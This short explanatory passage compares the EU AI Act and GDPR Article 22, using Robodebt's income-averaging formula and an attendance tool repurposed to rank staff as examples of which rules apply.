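A simple formula can fall outside the AI Act and still be covered by the GDPR. According to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Software that only divides a yearly income by 26, as Robodebt's did, probably isn't covered. The GDPR's Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind, so a European agency that sent debt notices this way would have to comply with it.

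The same tool can also move from one row of the table to another. The attendance report is exempt because it gives no scores, flags nobody and leaves all evaluation to the managers. If a manager then asks the tool to rank staff by punctuality and give the best shifts to those at the top, that one request makes the use high-risk. Under Article 25 of the Act, a firm that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's legal duties, including, from December 2027, the logging and oversight that Articles 12 and 14 require.
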